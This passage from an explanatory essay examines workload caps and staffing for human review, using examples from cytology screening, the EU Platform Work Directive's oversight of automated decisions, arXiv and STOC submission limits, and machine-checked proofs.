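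A regulator shouldn't set a cap by dividing the working day by the time per slide, because that would repeat the mistake behind the limit of 200. At 30 seconds each, a screener could in theory examine 960 slides in eight hours, but Du and colleagues' study was retrospective and didn't test how well anyone works at that speed all day. Hologic (2024) tells laboratories to set individual limits for people using Genius, which is sensible only if supervisors measure accuracy as well as speed.

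### Enough people to do the work

A cap protects the review time for each item but doesn't provide staff to review the rest. If the benefits office capped its five officials at the number of drafts they can check properly, its queue would grow by 700 a day. The growing queue would make the staff shortage visible, whereas rushing hides it. To clear the queue, the office would need more staff or fewer claims.

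CLIA therefore also requires a laboratory to have "a sufficient number of cytotechnologists" for the work, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2010). The cap makes it possible to calculate a minimum. The Indianapolis laboratory processed about 90,000 Pap tests a year, all with the ThinPrep machine. At its usual rate of full reviews, and with 240 working days a year, that comes to a weighted 282 slides a day. Three screeners could handle this at the legal maximum, but it would take just over four at an average of 70 slides each per day. The laboratory employed ten, who also had other duties. A laboratory with only the legal minimum of staff would have little room for illness or difficult slides.

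The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) imposes a staffing duty but no workload cap. It covers companies that organise work through digital platforms, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps. Under Article 10(2), member states must require these companies to ensure "sufficient human resources for effective oversight and evaluation of the impact of individual decisions" that automated systems make or support. The staff must have the competence, training and authority to override those decisions, and the company may not dismiss or punish them for doing their job. This protection would have helped the Polish employment advisers who feared repercussions from their superiors.

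The directive doesn't require a person to check every automated decision. Companies must evaluate the decisions' effects at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. But a human must make every one of the most harmful decisions, those to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Workers can also ask for a review of certain decisions and must get a reply within two weeks.

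Suppose a delivery company considers 600 suspensions a week and each takes 20 minutes to review. That is 200 hours of work, enough for about seven people who each spend 30 hours a week on reviews. With only two reviewers, the company would find it very hard to show that its staffing was sufficient. But the phrase "sufficient human resources" refers to oversight and evaluation, so the company could argue that it doesn't cover time spent deciding on suspensions. That argument would be weak if the same employees did both jobs.

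Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A state that only copies the sentence leaves regulators and courts to decide what "sufficient" means. A state could instead require companies to report how many decisions they review, how long each review takes and how many hours their reviewers have. Inspectors could then compare review load with capacity, and the state would not have to impose one ratio on every company.

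### Two papers a month

An institution that accepts work from anyone can also limit submissions. arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, has limited each submitter to two papers a month since 1 October 2026. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), it called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. They rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

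A cap on submissions per person limits the total only if the number of people is also limited. Suppose 34,000 people submit one paper each in a month and 1,000 people submit six each, which makes 40,000 papers. A cap of two per person would cut the total to 36,000. If the number of submitters then grew by 12 per cent, the total would pass 40,000 again without anyone breaking the rule. Co-authors could also take turns submitting, and a prolific researcher could save some papers for the next month.

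Submissions to arXiv might have risen faster without its cap, so the October figure doesn't prove that the cap failed. But the cap can't guarantee moderators a manageable load. If the number of submitters keeps growing by a percentage each year, the load will eventually outgrow steady hiring, as it does in Naito's model.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows each author five submissions for its 2027 meeting. This limit is harder to evade because each paper counts towards every co-author's five. The organisers report in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that the two previous meetings drew about 800 submissions. The public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November. If papers have three authors on average, about 1,000 people could write that many without anyone exceeding the limit.

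To cap the number of papers it reviews, a conference would have to allocate a fixed number of places, perhaps by lottery or in order of arrival. That would protect reviewers' time but turn away some good papers unread. A benefits office can't cap claims this way, because people have a legal right to claim.

### Letting a computer check the proof

Computers can also save review time in mathematics by checking some proofs completely. An author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program tests whether each step follows from the previous ones under fixed rules of logic. The program checks every step equally thoroughly, however long the proof is or well known its author.

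Machine-checked proofs can reduce the work for reviewers. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers and checking a proof by hand takes 20 hours. If 400 papers come with machine-checked proofs, and a reviewer needs two hours to read the formal statement and definitions for each, the total checking time falls from 20,000 hours to 12,800. Other parts of the review would still take time.

Reviewers can't skip the formal statement, because the computer proves exactly what the author wrote, which may not be what the author meant. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 5 from 3 as natural numbers gives 0, since natural numbers can't be negative. A theorem that uses subtraction may therefore mean something different from the same formula in a textbook. A bad definition can do more damage, because if no object satisfies it, any claim about all such objects is true but worthless. Reviewers also need to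 check that the author hasn't added a convenient assumption or overstated the theorem in the paper's summary.

A machine-checked proof also doesn't show that its author understands it or that the result matters. STOC's organisers say AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. They now require a video in which an author explains the work, though reviewers will need time to watch it.

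A proof checker can verify more than a hyperlinked citation can. The link can show that a court case exists, but not that it supports the lawyer's argument. Like a proof checker, software in a benefits office could check the arithmetic of every award, but an official would still have to make sure that the income figure was the claimant's, and a lawyer would have to confirm that the program applied the rules in the statute.
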